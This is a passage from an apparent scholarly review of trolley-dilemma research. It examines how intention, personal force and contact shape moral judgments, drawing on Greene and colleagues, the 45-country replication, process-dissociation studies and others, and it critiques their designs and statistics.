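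The evidence that it made no difference whether the victims were used as a means is weaker than the evidence that acting on them mattered, because the experiment was too small to rule out a gap like the one Hauser and colleagues found in the loop pair. The bus is also a problem because, although the text said the train would reach the ten if the bus weren't on the loop, an empty bus would have stopped the train just as well. The rescue depends on the bus and not on the two people inside it, so someone who objects to using people could consistently approve of both redirections.

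The same point applies to the version in which the agent pushes the bus onto the track. That bus takes the place of the one with ten passengers, who are out of danger before the two are injured. An empty bus would also have saved them. If a means case is one where the rescue depends on the harm, then all three versions are side-effect cases. Ratings were still lower when the agent moved the victims, which suggests that what the agent acts on can matter even when the rescue doesn't require anyone's injury. The comparison doesn't isolate that feature, because the agent redirects an existing threat in the other two versions but not when moving the victims.

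Whether Waldmann and Dieterich's factor can be fully separated from intention depends on what "acting on the victim" means. If it means any act that changes where the victim goes, then a man who knocks someone off a narrow bridge while running to a switch acts on the victim without intending to. Greene and colleagues tested this story and found that people accepted his act about as readily as turning the trolley in the loop pair. Changing the victim's path is evidently not enough by itself to make people reject an act.

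"Acting on the victim" could also mean making the victim the target of the act, and Greene and colleagues note that Waldmann and Dieterich may have assumed this. If so, the runner on the bridge doesn't act on the victim, because his target is the switch. But then every act on a victim includes an intention to do something to that person, so the two factors can be separated in only one direction. An agent in a dilemma can use a victim without acting on him, as in the loop case, but can't target a victim without intending anything towards him. Waldmann and Dieterich accept part of this when they call acting on the victim a special case of using people as means. They add that their results leave open whether most people find using people as means immoral.

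### Does the agent intend the death?

Whether an agent uses the bus or its passengers is one form of the problem of closeness, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised against double effect with an example from war. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders of double effect hold that the terror bomber's act is wrong because he intends the deaths, while the strategic bomber's may be permissible.

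Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs people to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. His plan would still have succeeded if they came back to life afterwards. Strictly speaking, then, he intends only that they seem dead and foresees that they will die. If that reasoning excuses him, it also excuses the agent on the footbridge, who needs only the man's weight. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that someone could describe the footbridge push this way, and they call for a theory of how people divide an action into intended and unintended parts.

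The obvious reply is that the death is too close to what the bomber intends for him to call it unintended. This keeps the usual labels but requires a standard for how close is too close. McMahan raises a problem for the reply in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994). Some theorists say that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence intends only to incapacitate him, and McMahan finds this quite plausible. But if killing civilians is too close to making them seem dead to count as unintended, killing the attacker may be too close to incapacitating him. The reply would then threaten the self-defence case, in which Aquinas first drew the distinction. A loose standard of closeness may also turn some cases that dilemma authors meant as side-effect cases into means cases.

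William FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, looks for a more principled way to separate intended from foreseen harm. An agent intends a harm if the thing he aims at constitutes the harm, but not if it merely causes it. A trolley crushing a man's body is already a grave injury, so the footbridge push stays a means case. In the bone marrow operation, the paralysis would be a side effect if taking the marrow causes it later. Anyone who writes items using this test has to label the harm in each item (the collision, the paralysis, the death), not just the story as a whole.

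In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss argues that examples like Bennett's bomber persuade only because everyone recognises the agent's excuse as sophistry. Someone who shoots the first mammal he sees, knowing it to be a human being, can't claim that he meant to kill only a mammal. This suggests labelling items by asking ordinary readers whether the agent intended the harm. One advantage is that these are the judgments experimenters want to explain, but if Knobe is right, readers' moral verdicts may already have shaped their answers.

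Other writers drop the requirement that the agent intend the harm. In 1989, Warren Quinn revised double effect to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further a purpose through that involvement. The terror bomber and the agent on the footbridge both do this, whether or not they need anyone to die. Quinn also thought it harder to justify benefiting from a victim's presence than removing a victim as an obstacle. Mikhail's act trees offer a similar solution. The forbidden act on the main line of the footbridge tree is battery, so the push is a means case because the agent intends a harmful collision.

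These replies lead to different labels for the same stories, as a few examples show:

| Story | Does the rescue depend on the victim? | Does it depend on the harm? | Does the agent aim to affect the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | No |
| Footbridge push | Yes | On the collision, not the death | Yes |
| Bone marrow operation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Man pushed off a bridge to clear the way to a switch | No | No | Yes |
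| Bus with two passengers on the loop | No, only on the bus | No | Unclear |
| Gas corridor, badge version | Yes | Yes, his heart must stop | Yes |
| Gas corridor, sensor version | No | No | No |

The safest items have the same answer in every column. The badge version comes close, because Lena's plan fails unless Omar's heart stops. Bennett could still object that the door would also close if Omar's heart stopped for a minute and then restarted, but the gap between what Lena needs and what kills Omar is much smaller than in the footbridge case.

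The story in which the agent pushes a man off the bridge to clear the way is the hardest in the table to classify. Greene and colleagues use it as a case of intended harm because the agent must push the man to reach the switch. But they note that, strictly, only the push is necessary, not the resulting harm. If the man weren't there, the agent would reach the switch more easily. People who reject the act may object to the deliberate push without believing that the agent uses the man to save anyone.

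## What happens when intention is crossed with personal force?

People who reject pushing someone off a bridge may object to the force, to the intention, or only to the combination. Greene and colleagues ran four experiments to find out which. They first separated force from contact and distance, since all three change together in the classic pair, and then crossed force with intention.

### Force, contact and distance

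In Experiment 1a, a bystander called Joe is on a footbridge with a railway workman who is wearing a heavy backpack. The workman and his backpack together weigh enough to stop the trolley. Joe is too light to stop it himself, and there is no time to take the backpack off. The four versions of the story differ in how the workman ends up on the track.

| Version | Readers | How the workman falls | Contact | Personal force | Joe is close by |
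|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard footbridge | 154 | Joe pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pole | 72 | Joe pushes him with a pole | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nearby trapdoor | 160 | Joe opens a trapdoor with a switch beside the workman | No | No | Yes |
| Remote trapdoor | 82 | Joe opens the trapdoor from a distance | No | No | No |

Each version in the table lacks one feature of the version above it, so comparing neighbouring rows isolates contact, force and distance in turn. Each reader judged one version.

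Readers rated the push with the pole as less acceptable than the nearby trapdoor (d = 0.40, p = 0.006), an effect of force. The ratings for hand and pole did not differ significantly (p = 0.23), and neither did those for the two trapdoors (p = 0.74). The researchers concluded that contact and distance have no effect. They also argued that the effect of contact reported by Cushman, Young and Hauser in 2006 was really an effect of force.

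The evidence against an effect of contact is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The researchers' test statistic implies a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations between hand and pole, with a margin of error of about 0.28. The data are therefore also consistent with a contact effect as large as the effect of force.

Experiment 1b repeated the comparison with another story and a different scale. Five swimmers are drowning, and a speedboat can reach them in time only if it sheds weight. One passenger cannot swim and will drown if he leaves the boat. The researchers recruited 91 people online to rate the act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

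| How the passenger leaves the boat | Contact | Personal force | Mean rating (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | 2.28 (1.50) |
| The agent pushes him with an oar | No | Yes | 2.33 (1.20) |
| The agent accelerates and he tumbles off the back | No | No | 3.30 (1.58) |

Readers again rated the hand and oar versions almost the same (p = 0.89), and they rated the acceleration version higher than the oar version (d = 0.69, p = 0.02). With about 30 readers per version, the interval around d runs from roughly 0.13 to 1.25. The oar and acceleration versions differ in more than force, because the agent acts on the passenger in the oar version and on the boat in the acceleration version.

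The passenger is also not a means under Thomson's vanishing test, because if he vanished just before the agent acted, the boat would be light enough and the five would live. Personal force therefore seems to matter even when the agent removes the victim as an obstacle rather than using him to save the others.

### Adjusting for disbelief

Greene and colleagues asked readers to suspend disbelief and excluded those who said they could not or would not, who made up 31 of the 664 people in Experiment 1a. They also excluded ten people who said they were confused.

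Other readers may accept the story but still judge the act as if it would probably fail, which the researchers call unconscious realism. This is why they collected estimates of the real-world outcome (as described, worse or better), which they also used to adjust the loop ratings.

The researchers then added the three estimates to their statistical model as covariates, measurements that help to predict the rating. The model estimates how much the rating falls for each extra point of expected failure, lets this slope differ between versions, and compares the versions as though their readers had held the same expectations. In Experiment 1a, only the estimate of a worse outcome predicted the ratings (p = 0.02). In the main experiment on intention, the estimated probabilities of a worse outcome and of the described outcome both predicted them (p < 0.0001 for each).

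A person who expects the plan to fail will usually give it a low chance of working as described, so the estimates overlap. The model can correct for them as a group but cannot show which of them matters. The correction may also make the effect of the push look smaller than it is, if readers predict failure only to justify their dislike of the push.

### Crossing force with intention

Experiment 2a crossed two levels of force with two levels of intention and tested 366 readers. The researchers used the loop pair for the cases without force, and for the cases with force they wrote a new pair in which the victim is an obstacle.

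In both obstacle cases, a man on a narrow footbridge stands between Joe and the switch that would save the five. In the collide version, Joe knocks him off while running to the switch. In the push version, Joe must first push him out of the way. The researchers classified the collision as a side effect and the push as intended, because the push is a separate harmful movement that Joe's plan requires.

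Readers rated the obstacle push significantly lower than each of the other three cases, which did not differ significantly from one another. The gaps below are in standard deviations, converted from the researchers' test statistics.

| Case | Researchers' classification | Readers | Rating above the obstacle push | p-value for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle collide | Side effect, force | 70 | 0.58 | 0.0006 |
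| Loop | Means, no force | 152 | 0.41 | 0.004 |
| Loop with weight | Side effect, no force | 74 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Obstacle push | Means, force | 70 | – | – |

Without force, changing the intention shifted ratings by about 0.02 standard deviations, opposite to the direction double effect predicts. With force, it lowered them by 0.58. The interaction was significant (p = 0.006). The main effect of intention was also significant (p = 0.01), but it came entirely from the obstacle push. The loop pair had little power to detect a small effect, so the evidence that the push is judged worse than the collision is stronger than the evidence that intention makes no difference in the loop.

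Greene and colleagues report no main effect of force, giving F = 4.85 and p = 0.29 in both the manuscript and the journal version. One of these statistics is wrong, because in an experiment of this size F = 4.85 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which would be significant.

Combining the gaps in the table gives F values of about 6.5 for intention and 7.5 for the interaction, close to the printed 6.47 and 7.54. The same calculation gives an F value of about 1.0 for force, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3. The printed p-value for force therefore seems to be right and the F value a misprint, and the conclusion that force had no main effect stands. Force lowered ratings when Joe pushed deliberately, but the collision scored slightly higher than the loop with the weight, so the average effect of force was small.

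The researchers report 620 readers for Experiment 1a, but the four footbridge groups add up to 468. The difference, 152, is the size of the loop group in Experiment 2a, so the researchers may have collected the loop answers along with the footbridge answers and counted those readers in both experiments. If so, they may not have assigned readers at random across all four cases in the table, and the loop group could differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the story.

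### Nineteen older dilemmas

In Experiment 2b, Greene and colleagues tested whether the pattern held outside trolley stories by reanalysing ratings that Cushman, Young and Hauser had collected for 19 dilemmas about harmful actions. They kept most of the original classifications but replaced contact with personal force. Before the analysis, they classified two dilemmas without contact as involving personal force. They treated each dilemma as one data point to test whether the pattern would hold for other stories as well as other readers.

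| | Means | Side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 3.58 (5 dilemmas) | 4.25 (6 dilemmas) | 0.67 |
| Personal force | 2.92 (3 dilemmas) | 4.53 (5 dilemmas) | 1.61 |

The effect of intention was again larger with personal force than without it (p = 0.04 for the interaction). Force lowered ratings when the harm was a means (p = 0.05) but not when it was a side effect (p = 0.30). Unlike in Experiment 2a, intention also changed ratings without force, by about two-thirds of a point on the seven-point scale (p = 0.02).

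This result conflicts with the researchers' suggestion that intention operates only together with another factor, such as force. It is hard to decide between the two experiments because each has a weakness the other lacks. Experiment 2a relies on a single pair of trolley stories for the cases without force, while the 19 dilemmas in Experiment 2b cover more situations. But the means and side-effect dilemmas in Experiment 2b include different stories, with different victims, dangers and settings, and one of the four cells has only three dilemmas, so one unusual story there could shift the average considerably.

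### Is it the same intention in both pairs?

An interaction can show that force strengthens the effect of intention only if the change in intention is the same at both levels of force, which was not the case in Experiment 2a.

| | Loop pair (no force) | Obstacle pair (force) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between the two versions | What stops the trolley | How Joe moves the man |
| What Joe does | The same act in both versions | Runs into him, or pushes him |
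| The man's role | Stops the trolley, or does not | Is in the way in both versions |
| If the man were absent | The five die in one version and live in the other | The five live in both versions |

People may react more strongly to a deliberate push than to a change in what stops a trolley. The results would then look the same even if force had no effect.

The obstacle push is not a means case by the vanishing test, so the experiment also has no case that combines a means with force. Greene and colleagues concede that the push is not a means case. It averaged about 5 on the nine-point scale, roughly the same as the two trapdoor versions in Experiment 1a, and they suggest that it did not score even lower because Joe does not use the victim, whereas he does in all four footbridge versions.

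Whether intention seems to matter without force also depends on which story represents a means. Dropping the workman through a trapdoor is a means case without force, so it could have been used in place of the loop. Its rating was close to that of the obstacle push, so readers would probably have rated it well below the loop with the weight, and the experiment would then have shown an effect of intention without force. The loop is the cleaner choice if the drop is itself a further harm, as the researchers suggest.

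The obstacle story needs one more version to test whether the intention or the force matters. Joe could deliberately clear the bridge without personal force by opening a trapdoor under the man. If readers disliked this as much as the push, force would not explain the low rating.

An author could also make the same change of intention at both levels of force by combining the obstacle story with the loop. The man would either stand on the loop from the start or land there when Joe knocks him off the bridge on the way to the switch.

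| | The man's body stops the trolley | A weight behind him stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The man is already on the loop | Means, no force | Side effect, no force |
| Joe knocks him onto the loop while running to the switch | Means, force | Side effect, force |

The columns now differ in the same way in both rows. The rows still differ in more than force, since Joe also touches the man and moves him into danger, so this design could not isolate the effect of force. But if judgments differed more between the columns in the lower row, that could not be because the author had changed the intention differently there.

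To explain why force and intention might interact, Greene and colleagues propose that part of moral judgment monitors plans of action and rejects any plan whose goal includes harming someone by direct muscular force. A plan that kills by flipping a switch would not trigger this reaction, and neither would a collision the agent does not intend. They present this as a proposal for further research. The obstacle push fits the proposal awkwardly because the push is part of Joe's plan but the man's death is not.

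If the account is right, it weakens one argument some philosophers make for the doctrine of double effect, that it matches people's intuitions about cases. If those intuitions depend on intention only when the agent uses his muscles, a philosopher who trusts them seems committed to giving muscular force moral weight too, and few would defend that as a principle. A defender of double effect can reply that the 19 older dilemmas showed an effect of intention without force, and that Experiment 2a could easily have missed a small effect.

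### The replication in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments with a much larger and more varied sample. The study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. Laboratories in 45 countries recruited participants, 27,502 of whom completed the survey. The researchers divided the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, following a classification from the Moral Machine data.

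The planned exclusions were strict and removed 80.6% of the sample from the main analysis. The largest group, 52.7% of everyone who finished, already knew dilemmas of this kind. People were also excluded if they failed a question about the story they had just read, found the material confusing, had technical problems, were not native speakers of the survey language or answered carelessly. Many were excluded for more than one reason.

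Greene had warned about familiarity while the journal was reviewing the plan. In a comment included in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, he wrote that 60% of the online participants in a recent experiment by his laboratory had met such a dilemma before. He argued that people who remember the push from the footbridge will have it in mind when they read about the trapdoor. They may then see that only the mechanism differs and give the same verdict, even though the experimenter showed them only one story, and that would shrink the effect of force.

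Bago and colleagues therefore also ran the analysis with familiar participants included. Contrary to their expectation, the interaction was about as large or larger. They suggest that familiarity might be correlated with something else, such as education, or might change how people respond, but their data cannot separate these explanations.

The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable under a model with the effect as under a model without it, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. The researchers counted factors above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, factors below 0.1 as strong evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive. The table gives the results with all exclusions applied.

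| Test | Story | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Trolley | 190 | 24 million | 80 |
| Personal force | Speedboat | 116,000 | 1,010 | 25 |
| Interaction of force and intention | Trolley | 0.59 | 9.4 | 154 billion |
| Interaction of force and intention | Speedboat | 0.43 | 0.36 | 222 |

The first study compared the pole with the nearby trapdoor, as Greene and colleagues had done, and found strong evidence for an effect of force in every cluster and with both stories. In the trolley version, the effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the Western cluster, 0.38 in the Eastern and 0.51 in the Southern, similar to the original 0.40. A separate comparison of the standard push with the pole found no evidence that contact had an effect. The finding that force matters when the victim's body stops the trolley is therefore well supported.

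The second study tested the interaction. In the Western trolley cases, the gap between means and side effect was 1.23 points wider with force than without it on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.64 points wider in the speedboat cases. The Southern trolley result just missed the threshold of 10, but passed it easily when participants familiar with the dilemmas were included. The Eastern results were inconclusive, though the trolley cases also gave strong evidence for the interaction when no participants were excluded.

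An inconclusive result in one region and a strong one in another do not show that the regions differ, as one of the journal's reviewers pointed out before the study began. In the second trolley study, the Eastern sample had only 323 people and the Southern one 690, against 2,971 in the Western cluster. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that the two smaller samples fell short of their target. They give that target as 1,800 people per cluster in the results, but as 1,800 per condition in each cluster in the methods. The second figure amounts to 7,200 per cluster, and the Western sample fell short of that too.

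Another reviewer had objected that the original plan relied entirely on variants of the trolley problem, and the editors asked for more stories. The speedboat cases met that request, but they are not an independent check, because every participant first judged a trolley case and then the speedboat case for the same condition, without a drawing. The researchers note that this order might have contributed to the smaller interaction in the speedboat cases.

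### What the replication changed

Bago and colleagues replaced two of the four original cases in the second study.

| Cell | Greene and colleagues | Bago and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Means, no force | Loop | Loop |
| Side effect, no force | Loop with weight | Standard switch |
| Side effect, force | Obstacle collide | Obstacle collide |
| Means, force | Obstacle push | Standard footbridge |

They describe the new cases as differing from the old ones only on the surface. Using the standard footbridge case fixes one fault, because the man on the footbridge is used as a means, unlike the man in the obstacle push. But the swap loses the controls of both original pairs.

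Without force, the comparison is between the switch and the loop, which differ in track layout and event order as well as in the man's role. With force, it is between the obstacle collision and the footbridge push. In the collision, Joe throws a switch to redirect the trolley, while on the footbridge he has no switch and throws a man in front of it. He also runs into the man in the collision but shoves him on the footbridge. Any of these differences could lead people to judge the footbridge push differently from the other three cases, which would produce an interaction.

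The replication is strong evidence that people, at least in Western countries, respond to these four stories as the interaction predicts. It is weaker evidence about intention and force, because a large sample makes estimates more precise but does not remove confounds.

The same problem affects a separate test of intention. The researchers compared the standard switch with the nearby trapdoor and found strong evidence of a difference in all three clusters, with Bayes factors from 35.5 (Eastern) to about 2 × 10¹⁵ (Western) for the trolley cases. They concluded that the effect of intention is universal among the cultures they tested. Neither case involves personal force or contact, so those two factors cannot explain the difference.

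The cases nevertheless differ in several other ways:

- The switch redirects an existing threat, while the trapdoor puts a man in danger who was safe before.
- The agent acts on the trolley in one case and on the victim in the other.
- The rescue comes before the harm in the switch case and after it in the trapdoor case.
- The agent is far from the victim in the switch case and next to him in the trapdoor case.

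The comparison also mixes two groups of participants, because the trapdoor case was in the first study and the switch case was in the second, which started later. The researchers assigned people to stories at random within each study but not between them. Comparing the switch and loop cases within the second study would be somewhat closer, since both stories redirect the trolley with a switch. Even that would not match the original loop pair, because the replication has no version with a weight.

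### Rules against harm and concern for outcomes

All of these experiments record a single verdict or rating. A low rating could mean that the reader strongly objects to harming people, cares little about saving the five, or both. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) tried to separate these two explanations in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, where "instrumentality" refers to whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

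The study used process dissociation, which requires two versions of each dilemma. In one example, a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and the only way to miss them is to swerve into an old woman. Swerving would break a rule against harm but produce the better outcome. In the other version, a group of children is standing where the old woman was, so swerving would both break the rule and produce the worse outcome.

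The method assumes that outcomes decide the answer with probability U. When they don't, the rule against harm leads the person to reject the act with probability D. Otherwise the person accepts it. This gives two equations:

- Rejection when the two agree = U + (1 − U) × D
- Rejection when the two conflict = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U. Dividing the rejection rate in the conflict version by (1 − U) gives D. In the largest of the three experiments, people rejected the harm in 75% of the dilemmas where the two agreed and in 40% of those where the two conflicted. These averages give U = 0.35 and D = 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62. The researchers calculated U and D for each person from 20 dilemmas.

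The first experiment, with 61 students, varied only whether the harm was a means. The second, with 88, also varied force, and the third repeated it online with 300 people after the researchers had registered their hypotheses. These are the results of the third experiment:

| | Side effect, impersonal | Side effect, personal | Means, impersonal | Means, personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the harm when rule and outcome conflicted | 78% | 66% | 56% | 41% |
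| D (pull of the rule against harm) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| U (pull of outcomes) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In all three experiments, making the harm a means rather than a side effect strengthened the pull of the rule (D) and weakened the pull of outcomes (U). Greene had proposed that an automatic emotional alarm responds to plans that include harm as a means but not to harm as a side effect. Ludwig and colleagues reasoned that such an alarm should raise D and leave U unchanged, because the number of lives at stake is the same either way. The drop in U counts against that prediction. People seem to care less about the benefit when someone's harm is the way to get it, which resembles Waldmann and Dieterich's claim that people neglect the five when the agent acts on the victim.

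The experiments do not support the interaction that Greene and colleagues found. In the third experiment, making the harm a means lowered acceptance by 22 points in impersonal dilemmas and by 25 points in personal ones, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.885). The second experiment showed a significant interaction in the opposite direction, with acceptance dropping by 29 points in impersonal dilemmas and 14 in personal ones. The researchers suspect that this was a chance result, since it disappeared in a sample more than three times as large.

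This is weaker evidence against Greene and colleagues than it seems, because "personal" means something different here. Ludwig and colleagues call a dilemma personal if the agent carries out the harmful act directly, and impersonal if the agent starts a process that causes the harm by itself. In their impersonal version of the car story, the driver swerves into a scaffold, which collapses on the old woman. But the driver who hits her with the car does not apply personal force either, because the engine and the car's momentum supply the force. Ludwig and colleagues also asked a different question, whether participants would perform the act themselves. Earlier research suggests that people accept harm more readily when they choose than when they judge someone else.

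The estimate of the effect of intention has a further weakness because the researchers varied only force within a story. Each story had a personal and an impersonal version, but the ten means dilemmas and the ten side-effect dilemmas were different stories. The researchers matched the two sets on some features, such as whether the agent benefits and whether the victim would have died anyway, but other differences in content could still account for part of the change in D and U. For instance, U might be lower in means dilemmas because readers found the rescues less convincing. Ludwig and colleagues recommend varying both intention and force within the same dilemma.

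## How large is the effect of intention once physical contact is removed?

Fourteen years before Ludwig and colleagues, another study had already varied intention within the same story, and did so for six stories. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, wrote 30 dilemmas and arranged them in 18 pairs. Six pairs differed in intention, six in contact, and six in whether the agent caused the harm by acting or by failing to act. Some dilemmas belonged to more than one pair. For example, in these three a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

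- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar, which slows down when it hits him.
- Frank pushes the man off the footbridge, with the same result.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track. The lever also drops a man off a footbridge onto the side track, where the boxcar hits him.

Evan and Frank form a contact pair, and Evan and Dennis form an intention pair. Evan and Dennis both endanger a previously safe man by pulling a lever, so the intention pair is much better matched than the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Two other features still change along with intention. Only Dennis redirects the boxcar, and the five people he saves are safe before it hits the man, whereas the five Evan saves are safe only afterwards.

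On the group's website, 332 people rated every dilemma from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In all six intention pairs, they rated the means case significantly lower.

| Story | Gap between side-effect and means case (points) | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Burning | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Boxcar | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Shark | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Speedboat | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Switch | 0.28 | 0.15 |
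| Chemical | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The average gap is 0.46 points, but it falls to 0.32 without the burning story. The average gap is 0.47 points for the six contact pairs and 0.89 for the six pairs of acts and omissions.

The standardised gap is the average gap divided by its standard deviation across people. If people's gaps followed a bell curve, a value of 0.16 would mean that about 56% rated the means case lower and 44% higher. For the burning story, 76% would have rated it lower. An author who used only the burning story would conclude that intention has a large effect, and one who used only the chemical story would conclude that it hardly matters.

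The burning story also appears in two contact pairs, one in which the agent intends the harm and one in which he only foresees it. Judging by the names of the pairs and the total number of dilemmas, the story seems to have come in all four combinations of intention and contact. Contact lowered ratings by 0.24 points when the harm was intended and by 0.37 when it was foreseen. The effect of intention was therefore slightly smaller with contact than without it, though it was more than one point in both cases. Greene and colleagues found the opposite pattern for force when they regrouped most of the same dilemmas, but the result for contact comes from a single story.

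Cushman and colleagues also asked people who had rated the means case lower to read the two texts side by side and explain their ratings. For the intention pairs, 32% of the explanations named a real difference that could account for the ratings, compared with 81% for acts and omissions and 60% for contact. In another 22%, people said they were unsure how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied that the two cases differed morally. The researchers concluded that people apply the distinction between means and side effects intuitively, without being able to state it.

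Another possibility is that some of these people had nothing to explain, because where the average gap is small, many people will rate the means case lower by chance. The researchers partly addressed this by controlling for the size of the rating gap in each pair, and the explanations still differed between the three kinds of pair. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though with only 18 pairs the correction is rough.

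### Do readers see a means as more intended?

A gap between means and side-effect cases could come from some other feature of the stories rather than from how readers see the agent's intention. To check, Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, gave 20 people the same dilemmas and asked, for each one, how far the agent intended the death, how much of a role he played in causing it, and whether the act was permissible.

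People rated the deaths in the means cases as more intended. But these ratings could result from disapproval, since Knobe found that people tend to call bad outcomes intentional. Cushman and Young therefore wrote a harmless version of every dilemma and gave these to 20 other people. For example, they replaced a driver who knocks a climber off a cliff while rushing five sick people to hospital with one who knocks a rock off a cliff while rushing to the theatre.

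People rated the outcome as less permissible, more intended and more clearly caused by the agent when it was a means. The table shows the size of each difference.

| Question | Gap in the moral dilemmas | Gap in the harmless versions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Intention | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Causation | 0.56 | −0.05 |

In the harmless versions, people saw nothing wrong with either act, but they still rated an outcome as more intended when it was a means. Their ratings of causation hardly differed. So readers seem to notice whether an outcome is part of the agent's plan even when nothing is morally at stake. This supports using the pairs to vary intention, although the sample was only 20 people.

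Readers might notice the intention but base their moral verdict on something else. Cushman and Young tested this in a second experiment by removing either the intention or the harm. In the means version of one story, a burglar running from a policeman knocks over a barrel that will hit a bystander, so that the policeman has to stop and help. In the side-effect version, the barrel makes the policeman dive out of the way and also hits a bystander. In some versions the harm happened as the agent expected, in others he expected it but it didn't happen, and in the rest he caused it by accident. Five hundred people online each read four such stories and rated how wrong the behaviour was, from 1 to 7.

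| What happens | Means | Side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent expects the harm and it happens | 5.75 | 5.44 | 0.31 |
| The agent expects the harm but it doesn't happen | 5.34 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| The agent causes the harm by accident | 2.37 | 2.76 | −0.39 |

The gap remained when the plan failed and nobody was hurt, but disappeared when the harm was an accident. These results suggest that readers respond to the agent's plan rather than to the victim's causal role, a question the story of Lena and the gas corridor also raised.

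These results don't carry over directly to trolley cases, because the agents in this experiment act out of self-interest. People judging a burglar may be judging what sort of person he is. Cushman and Young describe the effect as eliminated in the accident case, but the gap there is larger than the one for successful plans and in the opposite direction. If intention were the only difference between the stories, eliminating its effect should leave a gap of about zero. Some other difference between the stories may have affected the ratings, or the averages may be noisy.

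In a third experiment, Cushman and Young asked new online participants how wrong each act in the original dilemmas was, collecting about 100 answers per dilemma. The average gap between means and side-effect cases was 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, close to the 0.32 in the 2006 data when the burning story is excluded.

### Four features across 46 dilemmas

Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, tried to improve the large sets of dilemmas that neuroscientists had used for a decade, mainly those of Greene's group. They kept 23 stories and gave each a personal and an impersonal version. They also coded each version for intention, whether the agent is among the people saved, and whether the victim would have died anyway.

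The two versions of each story share almost the same first three sentences and are about the same length (130 words on average for the personal versions, 135 for the impersonal). All the dilemmas involve killing, because a story about lying might seem trivial next to one about killing. The words "kill" and "save" always appear in the second paragraph and never in the final question, because earlier work found that these words push readers towards different answers. The researchers also removed details that might make the victim seem to deserve to die. In an older dilemma about a nuclear accident, for example, the victim was the foreman of a plant that the reader suspected of breaking safety rules.

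The researchers matched dilemmas much less closely when comparing intention than when comparing force. They labelled 28 dilemmas as means cases and 18 as side-effect cases, but these are mostly different stories. In their means example, people trapped in a burning building use an injured person's body to break through the debris. In their side-effect example, someone on a sinking ship opens a hatch to let in oxygen and the hatch falls on a person's head. These examples differ in setting, danger and cause of death as well as intention. Across the whole set, the number of people saved ranges from five to thousands, and the researchers did not analyse the effect of this number.

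Intention also varies with force. Sixteen of the 23 personal dilemmas are means cases, compared with 12 of the 23 impersonal ones. At least four stories must therefore change from a means case to a side-effect case between their personal and impersonal versions, so comparing those versions does not isolate force. Christensen and colleagues explain that they could not balance the categories because they started from existing material.

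"Personal" here has the same broad sense as in the study by Ludwig and colleagues. The researchers also describe a side effect as "unforeseen" in one place and label it "accidental" throughout, though double effect concerns harm that the agent foresees. This wording probably had little effect on the answers, because readers had to know about the harm to choose. Half of the participants saw a final question that spelled out the harm in the side-effect cases, and their answers did not differ significantly from the other half's.

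Forty-three Spanish students rated how willing they would be to perform each act, from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). They were 0.31 points less willing on average when the harm was a means, but this gap depended heavily on the other features.

| Dilemmas | Side effect | Means | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.33 | 3.81 | 0.51 |
| Impersonal | 4.77 | 4.66 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Only others benefit | 4.68 | 3.87 | 0.81 |
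| The agent also benefits | 4.42 | 4.60 | −0.18 |
| The victim would have lived | 4.41 | 3.89 | 0.52 |
| The victim would have died anyway | 4.69 | 4.58 | 0.11 (not significant) |

The first two rows match the interaction Greene and colleagues reported, in which intention had almost no effect in impersonal dilemmas. The other rows suggest that this average could hide a larger effect in trolley-like dilemmas, where only others benefit and the victim would otherwise have lived. They also show that a writer who varies intention has to hold fixed who benefits and whether the victim would have died anyway.

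These gaps are less secure than their p-values suggest. Crossing the four features gives 16 categories with about three dilemmas each on average, and the seven personal side-effect dilemmas are spread across four of them. One unusual story could therefore account for much of a category's average. The researchers accounted for differences between people but not between stories, so their analysis can't show whether new stories would give the same pattern.

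### The pooled estimate

Feltz and May's meta-analysis combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. They searched for published work up to February 2017 and included 11 unpublished studies, because experiments that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal. They analysed three types of study separately. In 31, each person rated both means and side-effect cases on a scale. In 40, different people rated each kind of case, also on a scale. The other 30 used yes-or-no questions.

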